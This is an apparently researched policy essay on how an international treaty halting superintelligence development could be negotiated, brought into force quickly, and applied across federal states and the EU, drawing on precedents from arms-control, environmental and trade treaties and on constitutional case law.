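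The earlier MIRI draft would do more to restrain the great powers, since elected members could outvote them. It would do little to protect people from their own governments, because many of the elected members might be authoritarian too. To protect people, a treaty could forbid governments to use monitoring data for anything except enforcing the treaty, and let researchers appeal to an independent court if officials wrongly accused or detained them. Neither draft creates such a court. The MIRI draft's promise of asylum covers whistleblowers and their families, but not a researcher whose government has misused the rules.

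## How could the treaty be agreed in time?

A treaty can be delayed while governments negotiate the text, while enough of them ratify it for it to enter into force, and while they carry it out, which takes new laws, trained inspectors and, for this treaty, a search for chips. Finishing one stage quickly does not mean the next will be quick. Diplomats negotiated the 1996 nuclear test ban in under three years, but thirty years later it is still not in force. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress took another 18 months to pass the law that applied it to American companies.

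### How long earlier treaties took

| Treaty | Negotiated | Opened for signature | In force | Wait after signature | Condition for entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial nuclear test ban | October 1958 to July 1963 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 2 months | Ratification by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union |
| Early notification of nuclear accidents | July to September 1986 | September 1986 | October 1986 | 1 month | Consent of any 3 states |
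| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 to September 1987 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 15 months | 11 ratifications covering two-thirds of world consumption |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 to 1992 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 4 years 3 months | 65 ratifications |
| Comprehensive nuclear test ban | January 1994 to September 1996 | September 1996 | Not in force | 30 years so far | Ratification by 44 named states |
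| High-seas treaty | September 2018 to June 2023 | September 2023 | January 2026 | 2 years 4 months | 60 ratifications |

The two fastest treaties required relatively little of countries. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, experts drafted the notification convention in less than four weeks, but it only requires countries to warn others of an accident that could spread radiation across a border. The experts could also work from voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had published the year before, which is a good argument for drafting an AI treaty before any country wants to sign one.

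Three governments argued for almost five years, mostly about inspections, before they finished the 1963 test ban in a final ten-day round in Moscow. They reached agreement by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect, and went on to carry out hundreds of them. A halt on superintelligence could not leave out what is hardest to detect, since undetected projects are what it most needs to prevent. It would have the stakes of a nuclear treaty and at least as much technical detail as the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took 12 years to negotiate. Scher and colleagues note that START I took nine years of on-and-off talks between only two governments.

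### How much time is there?

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by more than twenty years. In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a 65% chance that "minimal AGI" will exist before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026). Minimal AGI means AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, about a more demanding milestone, AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it comes this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

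Part of the gap comes from the different milestones, neither of which is superintelligence. Recent experience supports the earlier dates. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) and found that the superforecasters were among those who most underestimated AI progress.

The treaty would need to take effect before AI can automate AI research, because capability might then rise far beyond human level within months or a few years. The MIRI draft is meant to stop progress before that point, for which its drafters in 2025 cited median forecasts ranging from 2028 to 2033. If Legg is right, only a treaty completed as quickly as the 1986 convention would arrive in time. If the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is right, governments could take as long as they took over chemical weapons, 17 years from the start of talks to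 entry into force, and still finish in time in the mid-2040s. Nobody knows which is right, so it makes sense to get the most important limits working first and negotiate the rest afterwards.

Delay also weakens the treaty's limits if the computation needed for a given level of ability keeps falling threefold each year. Suppose governments signed a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and it took effect four years and three months later, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did. By then, the computation needed would have fallen by a factor of about 3^4.25, or a little over 100. A model trained within the limit could therefore be as capable as one that took 10²⁶ FLOP when the ban was signed.

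A long wait would also reward companies that rushed. The MIRI draft lets people keep using any model that exists when the agreement enters into force, so every developer would want to finish its largest training run before then. The Montreal Protocol avoided a similar problem by measuring each country's cuts against its consumption in 1986, before the treaty was written. An AI treaty could let people keep using only the models that existed when talks began.

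### A framework first, limits later

In a framework convention, governments agree on an aim and create institutions, and leave firm limits to later protocols that each country can join separately. The ozone treaties worked this way. The Vienna Convention of 1985 did not limit any chemicals, but it gave governments a place to negotiate, and the Montreal Protocol followed two and a half years later.

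Starting with a framework convention can go badly, as it did with climate change. Governments signed one in 1992, and it entered into force in 1994. The Kyoto Protocol, which set the first binding limits on emissions, took effect only in 2005, and the United States never ratified it. A framework lets a government take credit for joining and then refuse the binding limits. A framework for AI could quickly set up a technical body and a register of data centres, but companies could legally go on training larger models until a protocol with binding limits took effect.

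A milder version would put the main limits in the treaty and leave the technical detail for later. The NPT left the details of inspections to agreements between each country and the IAEA. The MIRI draft partly follows this approach, referring in at least seven places to annexes that nobody has written, including ones defining an AI chip and setting out how inspectors would monitor factories. This makes the text shorter and easier to sign. But governments would have to register their chip clusters within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, which they could hardly do while still arguing about which chips counted. The definition of an AI chip would therefore have to be ready when the treaty took effect, though the rules for destroying broken chips could wait.

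### Applying the treaty before it is in force

Governments can save time by applying a treaty provisionally while their legislatures consider it. The 1986 nuclear accident convention let any state do this from the day it signed. When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, it promised to apply the convention without waiting the usual 30 days. The most successful case is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which governments applied provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

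Provisional application is legally binding, sometimes more than governments expect. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former owners of the oil company Yukos under an energy treaty that Russia had signed but never ratified. But governments can leave provisional application more easily than full membership. Unless the states agree otherwise, a government can end it by telling the others that it no longer intends to join, whereas a party to the MIRI draft would have to give a year's notice to withdraw. Provisional application also has to fit a country's existing laws. The trade agreement let governments keep older laws that conflicted with many of its rules, and an American president who applied an AI treaty provisionally could not make banned training a crime without Congress.

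Some parts of an AI treaty suit provisional application better than others. The United States and China could agree to freeze their largest training runs from the day they signed, and if one backed out, the other could start again having lost only some time. But a country that gave its rival a list of its secret data centres could not take the information back. It would be safer to apply the freeze provisionally and exchange these lists after ratification. Satellites could check part of the freeze in the meantime, since the largest data centres are hard to hide.

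### A political promise first

Leaders can make a non-binding commitment in a day. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests in late 1958 without a treaty, while their diplomats negotiated one. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961. Within two months it had exploded the largest bomb in history, so it had evidently prepared during the pause.

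A similar promise on AI could stop the largest training runs sooner than any treaty, and the experience might build trust. But it would have no legal force and, unless it included inspections, few ways to check compliance. A government could also keep its promise while its companies gathered chips and designed the next model, ready to start training as soon as the pause ended.

The staged plan in the MIRI draft begins with a promise of this kind, though not a promise to pause. Scher and colleagues present the plan as one hypothetical path, not a recommendation. In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders would issue a joint declaration on responsible AI, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other essential services, and begin to track chips. In the second, the two countries would open secure lines between senior officials, give each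 other confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, and announce major training runs in advance. They would negotiate the ban on large runs and test ways of monitoring chips only in the third stage. The full agreement would take effect in the fourth. The last two stages cover solving the safety problems and eventually using those solutions to build superintelligence.

This is closer to how arms control has usually developed, and governments could start it without the political will for a halt. But the plan has no dates and no events that would trigger the next stage, and nothing limits training until stage four. That is hard to reconcile with the drafters' warning that, during any delay, more chips will spread and governments may build secret data centres. Advance notice of each other's largest training runs might also encourage the two countries to race. The plan would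 be stronger if the leaders' first declaration set a date for the halt, to take effect unless both agreed to postpone it.

### Starting the practical work early

Countries can do much of the practical work before a treaty is in force. The best example is the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty. Its signatories set up a preparatory commission, which has built more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories around the world. This network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, although on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force.

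For AI, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments use the time before entry into force to estimate how many chips other countries have and where. Sales records from chip makers and server companies for the previous few years would help. Governments could also share the locations of their large data centres, set up hotlines and pay for research on monitoring, and none of these steps requires a treaty.

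Once the treaty was in force, the 120-day deadline for declaring chips and moving them into monitored sites would be tight. Locating the largest data centres might take days or weeks, but chips from small clusters may have to go into buildings that have not been built yet. The drafters therefore mention a faster, tiered schedule. Data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would have to be declared and under monitoring within 10 days, those with more than 10,000 within the next 30 days, and smaller ones later. Most of the computing power that matters would come under inspection within six weeks, but owners of smaller clusters would have more time to hide them.

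### What a consensus rule cost in Geneva

Talks on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention, show how much a decision rule can delay an agreement. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a framework convention with five protocols. One protocol, agreed in 1995, banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

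At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding agreement, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that existing law was enough.

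Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened. The account comes from Lex International, a group that campaigns for such a treaty. Russia held up the agenda on Monday. By Thursday evening every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and later "an instrument". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions had been removed.

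Experts will now spend 2027 and 2028 writing a text, and governments will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The majority had wanted a finished treaty by then. Treaty conferences normally require a two-thirds majority, which would have been 86 votes if all 128 parties had voted. The 98 states would therefore have won comfortably if they had all attended and voted yes.

JURIST reports that the conference's Swiss president called the result a "significant step forward" and noted that the consensus rule had prevented an immediate mandate for a treaty. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, saw a "glass half full or half empty", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), Max Tegmark, who counts this as the fourteenth year of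 talks, urged frustrated governments to "take the issue elsewhere".

This has worked before. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines left the same convention in 1996, and 122 countries signed their own treaty 14 months later. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the treaty can still save lives because every member that clears its minefields makes its own people safer. But a halt on superintelligence without the United States and China would protect hardly anyone.

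The 1996 test ban also changed forums. India blocked it that August in a negotiating conference that worked by consensus, so Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it within weeks by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty cannot enter into force until India ratifies it, and India has never signed.

### Who could block entry into force?

As of May 2026, none of the fifteen articles in the MIRI draft specifies when the agreement would enter into force. This is a serious gap because the draft's 120-day deadlines and three-yearly reviews run from that date. Under the default rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, every state that negotiated the text would have to consent. That would be fine if the United States and China negotiated alone, but if forty countries took part, any one of them could delay the agreement for the rest.

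A simple count of ratifications avoids this problem, and no single country can block the treaty. But 60 countries could bring it into force without covering much of the world's AI computing. By Epoch AI's incomplete 2025 figures, the United States had about 75% of that computing, China 15% and everyone else 10%. Countries have added a lot of computing since then, but these shares are good enough to test a formula.

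Naming the countries that must ratify a treaty before it takes effect ensures that they are all covered, but it also gives each of them a veto. The 1963 test ban named three countries and took effect two months after it was signed. The 1996 ban names 44 and is still not in force, because nine of them have no ratification in place. These include the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

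The treaty could instead require ratification by countries that together hold a set share of the world's AI computing, much as the Montreal Protocol did with consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals. A country could then block the treaty if the rest of the world held less than the required share. If that share were two-thirds, blocking would take more than a third of the world's AI computing, which the United States has and China does not. The United States would also meet the condition by itself, so it could be bound to a halt while China carried on. China could block the treaty only if the required share were above 85%.

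With a 90% threshold, both countries would have to ratify, and their combined shares would just meet it. But the estimate of China's share is doubtful. If China actually held 9%, the other countries could reach 90% without it, and it would lose its veto. Governments would also have to agree whether a data centre in Malaysia that belongs to an American company counts as Malaysian or American. And they would need to know each country's share before the treaty's own declarations and inspections had begun.

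When a large country drops out, another can also gain the power to block a treaty. To take effect, the Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with 36%, could not block it alone. But after the United States refused to ratify in 2001, the others had only 64%, so the treaty could not take effect without Russia's 17%. Russia ratified in late 2004, after agreeing terms with the European Union for joining the World Trade Organization.

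| Condition for entry into force | Who could block it | Least share of AI computing covered at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Any 60 ratifications | No single country | Close to zero |
| The United States and China | Either | 90% |
| 44 named states, including both | Any of the 44 | More than 90% |
| Two-thirds of world AI computing | The United States | 75% |
| 90% of world AI computing | The United States or China | 90% |
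| The United States, China and two of Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea | The United States or China, or two of the three suppliers together | More than 90% |
| No condition in the text | Every state that negotiated it | Whatever the negotiators hold |

A short list of required ratifiers, with some flexibility, looks best. Naming the United States and China would give neither extra leverage, since a halt would fail anyway if either stayed out. Requiring two of the three supplier countries would bring in much of the chip supply chain without letting any one of them hold out for a better deal, and Taiwan could join through a separate arrangement. Other countries could ratify later without delaying the treaty's start.

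Even this formula could not make legislatures ratify the treaty faster. American ratification normally needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 of the 100 can block a treaty. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999. The freeze on large training runs would therefore need to apply provisionally from the day of signature, or companies could train the models the treaty was meant to prevent while legislatures debated ratification.

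## Can a national government bind its states, provinces or regions?

Under Articles 27 and 29 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country that ratified the superintelligence treaty would normally be responsible for complying with it throughout its territory, even if its own laws gave the relevant powers to states, provinces or regions.

In 1929 a French-Mexican claims commission held that a country is responsible under international law for the acts of its states, even where its constitution gives the central government no control over them. One reason, according to the International Law Commission (the UN body that codifies international law), is that most states and provinces have no legal standing of their own in relations between countries.

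The rule does not guarantee that a state will obey. In March 1999 Arizona was about to execute Walter LaGrand, a German citizen whom officials had not told of his right to contact his consulate. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) ordered the United States to do everything it could to stop the execution, and added that Arizona's governor had to respect the country's international obligations. Arizona executed him the same day. The court ruled in 2001 that the United States had broken international law, too late to save LaGrand. A ruling that came after a company had built a superintelligence would also be too late, so a national government needs the power to prevent violations.

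| | Who approves a treaty | Who can pass the laws to carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Two-thirds of the senators present, though there are alternatives | Congress |
| Canada | The federal cabinet | Parliament or the provinces, depending on the subject |
| Australia | The federal government | The federal parliament, on almost any subject |
| India | The national government | The national parliament, on any subject |
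| Germany | The federal parliament, and the states where their exclusive powers are at stake | The federal or state parliaments, depending on the subject |
| Belgium | Every parliament, federal or regional, whose powers the treaty touches | The same parliaments |
| China | The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress | The central authorities |
| European Union | EU governments, usually with the European Parliament's consent, and often each member separately | The EU or its members, depending on the subject |

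### The United States

American presidents have two alternatives to a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Congress can approve an agreement by ordinary law, as it did with the 1972 freeze on missile launchers. That takes a majority in each house, although the Senate usually needs 60 of its 100 votes to end a debate. A president can also join an agreement alone if existing law already gives the government enough authority, as Barack Obama did in 2013 with the Minamata Convention on mercury pollution. A halt on superintelligence would probably be too big a commitment for a president to make alone. A 1961 law requires either a treaty or an act of Congress before the United States limits its armaments in a militarily significant way, and a halt that covered military AI might well count as such a limit.

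Other countries could rely on an agreement made in any of these ways. Under Article 46 of the Vienna Convention, a country can escape a treaty because its leaders broke domestic rules in joining it, but only if the violation was obvious and the rule was fundamentally important.

The Supreme Court has given Congress wide power to carry out treaties. In 1913 Congress passed a law to protect migratory birds, and two lower courts ruled that the subject belonged to the states. The United States then made a treaty on the birds with Britain, which was acting for Canada, and Congress passed a new law to implement it. Missouri challenged the new law, but the Supreme Court upheld it by seven votes to two in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920). The Court held that a valid treaty allows Congress to pass the laws needed to carry it out, even on subjects Congress could not otherwise regulate.

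A halt on large training runs would hardly need this extra power. The Constitution already lets Congress regulate commerce between states, and AI companies buy chips and sell services across the whole country. Congress could probably regulate even a hobbyist with a few chips at home. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Court allowed Congress to ban marijuana that people grew for their own use, because a national ban would be hard to enforce if home growers were exempt.

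But Congress would have to use its power. In 2004 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found that the United States had failed to tell 51 Mexican prisoners of their right to consular help, and ordered it to review their cases. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply. Texas refused. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court sided with Texas by six votes to three, and Texas executed José Medellín, one of the prisoners, that August. In the UN Charter, the United States "undertakes to comply" with the ICJ's decisions. The Supreme Court read this as a promise of future action by the government, not as a rule that judges could apply directly, and held that the president could not turn the promise into domestic law without Congress.

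An American judge would probably respond the same way to the main obligation in the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues. Under Article I, each party "prohibits and prevents" the development of superintelligence within its borders. This is addressed to governments, so the judge would probably not enforce it against a company until Congress had passed a law.

The law would also have to be explicit about covering local conduct. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, spread toxic chemicals on the car, mailbox and door of a friend who was pregnant by Bond's husband. She did so at least 24 times, and the friend burned her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously threw out the conviction. Six justices held that Congress had not clearly said it meant the law to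 cover such a local crime, which Pennsylvania could have prosecuted itself. They did not reconsider *Missouri v. Holland*, but Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas wanted to reject its holding that a treaty can expand Congress's powers.

Bond's lawyers could argue that her crime had nothing to do with chemical warfare, but a secret training run above the limit would be what an AI treaty was meant to stop, even if all the chips were in one building. Congress should still write the numerical limits into the law and state that they apply to activity within a single state, so that defendants can't argue that their crime was purely local. It should also specify which state laws it overrides, since Rubenstein points out in *Federalism & Algorithms* (2025) that states remain free to regulate AI where Congress has not acted.

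The US Constitution prevents Congress from commandeering state governments, meaning ordering them to carry out federal policy. In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not force a state either to regulate radioactive waste or to take ownership of it. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), it struck down a requirement that local police chiefs run background checks on handgun buyers. The Court has never decided whether the same limit applies when Congress is carrying out a treaty.

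So Congress could ban a data centre directly, but it could not order a county to refuse it a building permit. To find hidden chips, Congress could send federal inspectors, require electricity companies to report large new customers, or pay states to help, but it could not make a state's electricity regulator do the searching. In *Printz*, the Supreme Court left open whether Congress can require states simply to hand over information. That could matter because state regulators' records may show which buildings use unusually large amounts of power.

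States that own chips would get no special treatment. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) the Court explained that the rule against commandeering does not apply when Congress regulates an activity in which both states and private parties take part. The MIRI draft would require registration of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, which MIRI describes as about the size of a well-funded university lab's cluster. Congress could apply that requirement to the University of California as well as to Google.

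### Canada, Australia and India

Canada's national government can ratify a treaty that it has no power to carry out. In 1935 it ratified three international labour conventions, on working hours, weekly rest and minimum wages, and Parliament passed laws to implement them. In 1937 the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court, struck down the laws because labour was a matter for the provinces. Canada's constitution gives Parliament power to carry out treaties that Britain made for the Empire, but the judges ruled that this power did not cover treaties that Canada made for itself.

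The *Labour Conventions* decision is still the law, and it makes Canada slow to join some treaties. Canada did not ratify a 1973 convention on the minimum working age until 2016, after its provinces had met the convention's requirements.

In Canada, a ban on dangerous training runs would probably survive a constitutional challenge, because Parliament could rely on its power over criminal law or its power over matters of national concern that the provinces cannot handle separately. In 2021 the Supreme Court upheld a national minimum price on carbon emissions under the second power, by six votes to three. It considered whether one province's refusal to cooperate would defeat the scheme and seriously harm people elsewhere. Superintelligence seems to fit this test as well as anything could. But the provinces would keep control of much of the electricity system and most employment law, so the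 federal government might need their help to find hidden chips or to protect whistleblowers from dismissal.

Australia's national parliament has broader power. In 1983 Tasmania was building a hydroelectric dam in a wilderness on the World Heritage List. The national parliament passed a law to stop it, relying partly on the World Heritage Convention, and the High Court upheld the main ban four to three. The constitution's power over "external affairs" therefore lets the national parliament carry out a genuine treaty even on subjects that normally belong to the states. The law must fit the treaty's purpose, so the government could not use a treaty halting large training runs as a pretext for taking over all computing policy.

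Article 253 of India's constitution allows the national parliament to make any law needed to carry out a treaty or a decision of an international conference, even on matters normally left to the states. Parliament used this power in 1981 to pass a national air pollution law, following a 1972 UN conference in Stockholm. To carry out a treaty on superintelligence, parliament could ban a training run in Karnataka without the state legislature's consent, though the national government would probably need help from the state's police.

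### Germany and Belgium

Germany's constitution requires the federal government to consult a state before concluding a treaty that affects its particular circumstances. Under the 1957 Lindau Agreement, the federal government also seeks the consent of all the states before committing the country on subjects that belong exclusively to them. The need for this became clear the same year, when the Constitutional Court ruled that the federal government could not make Lower Saxony follow the school rules in a 1933 treaty with the Vatican.

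Germany's federal parliament can legislate on crime and the economy, so no state could lawfully permit training that a federal law had banned. But the states could still make enforcement harder, because they run most universities and normally administer federal law with their own officials. Unless the federal government set up its own inspectorate, international inspectors might have to deal with 16 sets of officials, some of them employed by the same state that runs the university being inspected.

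Belgium's regions have more power over treaties. If a treaty affects their responsibilities, their parliaments must approve it, and the national government cannot sign without their agreement. In October 2016 the parliament of Wallonia, a region of 3.6 million people, refused to let Belgium sign a trade deal between Canada and the European Union, which had about 510 million people. Wallonia objected mainly to special courts in which foreign investors could sue governments. After days of talks, it got written assurances and a promise that Belgium would ask the EU's highest court whether these courts were lawful. The EU and Canada signed the deal on 30 October, three days late.

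A three-day delay would not matter to an AI treaty, but Wallonia could have held out much longer. Belgium's regions and language communities control a good deal of research policy, which would probably give their parliaments a say over the MIRI draft's research restrictions. Flanders would also have an important economic interest to defend, because it helps to fund imec, one of the world's leading centres for chip research. The risk of a long delay is another reason not to require every negotiating country to join before the treaty takes effect. Belgium could join late without leaving many of the world's AI chips outside the treaty.

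Some regions can also make agreements with foreign governments. Swiss cantons can do so within their own powers, and so can German states, with federal consent. The US Constitution bars states from making treaties, but California has a carbon-market agreement with Québec that survived a legal challenge from the first Trump administration. Such agreements would be a poor substitute for a country joining the treaty. The International Law Commission notes that a country dealing directly with a region may have agreed to hold only that region responsible for a breach. If a canton broke its promise to limit AI training, other countries might then have no claim against Switzerland.

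### China

China is a unitary state, so the central government can take back any power its provinces hold. Once the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress approved an AI treaty, no province could legally object. Hong Kong and Macau are partial exceptions. The central government decides whether each treaty applies to Hong Kong, after asking the territory's government for its views. An AI treaty should cover both territories from the start, especially since smugglers could use Hong Kong's busy port to move chips.

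Local officials carry out much of national policy, however, and they may have reasons to do it badly, such as the investment and prestige a data centre brings to their province. In 2021 China banned Bitcoin mining, which, like AI, uses buildings full of computers and a lot of electricity. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell to zero that July but was back to about a fifth by January 2022, because people were mining in secret. The estimate is only approximate because it relies on internet addresses, which miners can disguise.

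China's central government would probably try harder to enforce a halt on superintelligence than a ban on Bitcoin mining. But a foreign inspector who found hidden chips in China could not be sure whether national officials had approved the project or a city had hidden it from them. The treaty would need to hold China responsible in both cases, because otherwise the central government could blame local officials for its own secret project.

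### The European Union

In some areas, such as trade, only the EU can make agreements. In others, it shares the power with its 27 members. Article 4 of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to the members alone. When an agreement covers both EU and national powers, the EU and its members often sign it together. Lawyers call this a mixed agreement, and the trade deal that Wallonia held up was one. Each member usually ratifies a mixed agreement under its own constitution.

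The EU can also gain the sole right to make an agreement that would affect laws it has already passed. Its AI Act already regulated much of what the Council of Europe's AI convention covers, which helps to explain how the EU joined the convention without any of its members becoming parties. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025) sets out a proposed decision to approve the convention "on behalf of the Union", and the EU then ratified it.

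The EU could not join a halt on superintelligence in the same way. The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military or national security purposes, or most research before a product reaches the market. A halt would have to cover both. It would also involve intelligence agencies and let foreign inspectors into military sites, so the member states would need to be parties to the treaty themselves.

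Nuclear inspections provide a useful model. In 1973 Euratom, the European organisation for nuclear energy, and its members without nuclear weapons signed an inspection agreement with the IAEA. Inspectors from both the IAEA and the European Commission visit nuclear sites. Under an AI treaty, each EU member could likewise promise to prevent forbidden training, while the EU could join for the parts it controls and its inspectors could help with the checks.

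The MIRI draft does not yet allow the EU to join. Its opening words describe the parties as "the States concluding this Agreement", and the EU is not a state. A new provision could let it join, or EU governments could authorise the member states to join on its behalf. They did that in 2007 for a convention on seafarers' working conditions that only states could join.

Splitting the treaty might also help. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the EU needed its members' consent to conclude a trade deal with Singapore, because of parts such as the rules on disputes with investors. The EU then divided the deal in two. The trade part took effect in 2019 without ratification by national parliaments, but the investment part needed every member to ratify it. A separate agreement on chip sales could similarly take effect while Europe's parliaments considered the halt itself. The Netherlands,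 whose chip-making machines matter most, would still need to approve the halt early.

### Three ways to write the treaty

A treaty can limit a federal country's duties, extend them expressly to every part of the country, or not mention the issue. The Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) takes the first approach. Article 33 lets a federal country reserve the right to accept obligations only in a way consistent with its division of powers, though the convention must still apply to the central government. Where a state or province has the power to act and the constitution does not oblige it to legislate, the central government only has to inform it of the relevant provisions, with a "favourable opinion", and encourage it to carry them out.

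This would be a serious loophole in a ban on superintelligence. Suppose that only a country's provinces could license data centres, and one of them allowed a forbidden training run. The national government would have met its treaty obligations if it had written to the province recommending a refusal. Companies would also have a reason to look for the most permissive province. A unitary state such as France could not use this loophole, so the same treaty would impose stricter obligations on it than on a federation.

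The convention's scope would make it unsuitable for a halt even without this clause. Countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a superintelligence without breaching the convention, at least until it began tests that could cause such interference.

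The convention is not yet in force either. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Canada and Switzerland, but only one ratification, the EU's. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, and the EU is not a member. Even if the other four arrived in December 2026, the convention would not take effect until 1 April 2027. None of the federal countries had used the reservation in Article 33 by late October, but they can still do so when they ratify.

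The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, one of the main UN human rights treaties, takes the opposite approach. Its Article 50 extends the treaty to all parts of federal states "without any limitations or exceptions". But when the United States ratified it in 1992, it added its own interpretation, under which the national government would carry out the covenant where it had jurisdiction and state and local governments would do so elsewhere. A treaty with a firm clause therefore also needs to prevent governments from weakening that clause through statements they attach when they ratify.

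The MIRI draft appears to take the third approach. Neither Article I nor MIRI's summary of all fifteen articles mentions states or provinces. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty that doesn't mention them should still bind each party across its whole territory. But the omission also allows a government to attach a federal reservation when it ratifies, unless the reservation would defeat the treaty's purpose. Countries could argue for years about whether it would.

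The draft includes some of the provisions that a federation would need. Article IX requires each party to create or empower a national agency to enforce the research restrictions. In the earlier draft, *Article IX* on the If Anyone Builds It website also requires parties to pass any laws they need to punish forbidden research. Neither version requires such laws to be in place before the treaty takes effect.

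The treaty must expressly apply to every part of each country, because a single breach could defeat the ban. Scher and colleagues write that a breakout "cannot be allowed to happen even once", so the treaty cannot excuse a party because the breach happened in a province. A federal clause would gain little, since the United States, China, India and Australia can all legislate for their whole territory, and Canada probably could. The best argument for such a clause is that some countries might refuse to join without one. That is a good reason to include one in a human rights convention, where partial compliance still helps many people, but partial compliance with this ban could leave room for the one breach that defeats it.

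Less important duties could have a softer rule. If a Canadian province was slow to protect whistleblowers' jobs, the national government might reasonably get extra time to persuade it. The limits on training and the right to inspect chips should have no such exception. In plain words, the clause could read:

1. This agreement applies to every part of a country that joins it, including all its states, provinces, regions and territories.
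2. The country is responsible if any of them allows forbidden training or blocks an inspection. It may not use its constitution or other laws as an excuse.
3. Before ratifying, a country must have laws in force that ban this training everywhere on its territory and allow inspectors in. It must also name a national authority with the power to shut down a data centre.
4. The European Union may join alongside its members. If they do not say which of them is responsible for a duty, all of them are.
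5. No country may weaken this article through a reservation, declaration or statement of interpretation.

The fourth paragraph borrows a rule from the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Under that convention, the EU and its members are all liable if they fail to tell another party in reasonable time who is responsible for a matter. Without such a rule, if a country complained about a data centre in Ireland, the Irish government might refer it to the EU, which might then refer it back on the grounds that the matter concerned Irish national security.

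Requiring countries to pass laws first would slow ratification, but it would prevent a gap like the one that followed American ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Other governments could also read the new law before relying on it. The American chemical weapons law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the convention gives countries no general right to refuse. If Congress put a similar exception into an AI law, China would know before the treaty took effect and could withhold ratification until Congress removed the exception.

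## Which tasks should fall to which level of government?

Even where a national government can overrule its states, it may do better to leave some of the work to them. Under the principle of subsidiarity, each task should go to the lowest level of government that can do it adequately. For this treaty, that level mostly depends on whether one lax jurisdiction would defeat the purpose, and on who has the information and the staff. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes a similar test from economics, under which the government in charge should also bear the full effects of its choices. A county that hosted a secret training run would fail this test, because it would collect the property tax but bear only a small part of the global risk.

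### Seven tasks

Every country's limits on training have to meet the same minimum standard, because developers could otherwise move to wherever the limit was highest. The treaty's technical body also has to approve large training runs, since it would see every application and could keep one list of approved methods. A national agency is better placed to license companies, since it can check their owners, finances and criminal records.

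National governments could delegate some of the licensing to lower levels of government. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every commercial reactor itself, but it lets about 40 states license most radioactive material in hospitals and factories. The states' rules must be compatible with federal ones, and the commission can take back that authority. A national AI agency could similarly let a state supervise university clusters slightly above the 16-chip limit.

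Towns and counties can decide whether to allow a data centre, as long as a building permit does not give anyone the right to install unregistered chips there. Inspections require foreign inspectors, because no government can credibly verify its own compliance, but national officials have to ensure that those inspectors can enter the sites.

Receiving whistleblower reports is the one task that every level should share. An unresponsive office does little harm if an employee can go to another, so a worker in San Francisco should be able to report to the state of California, the federal government or the technical body.

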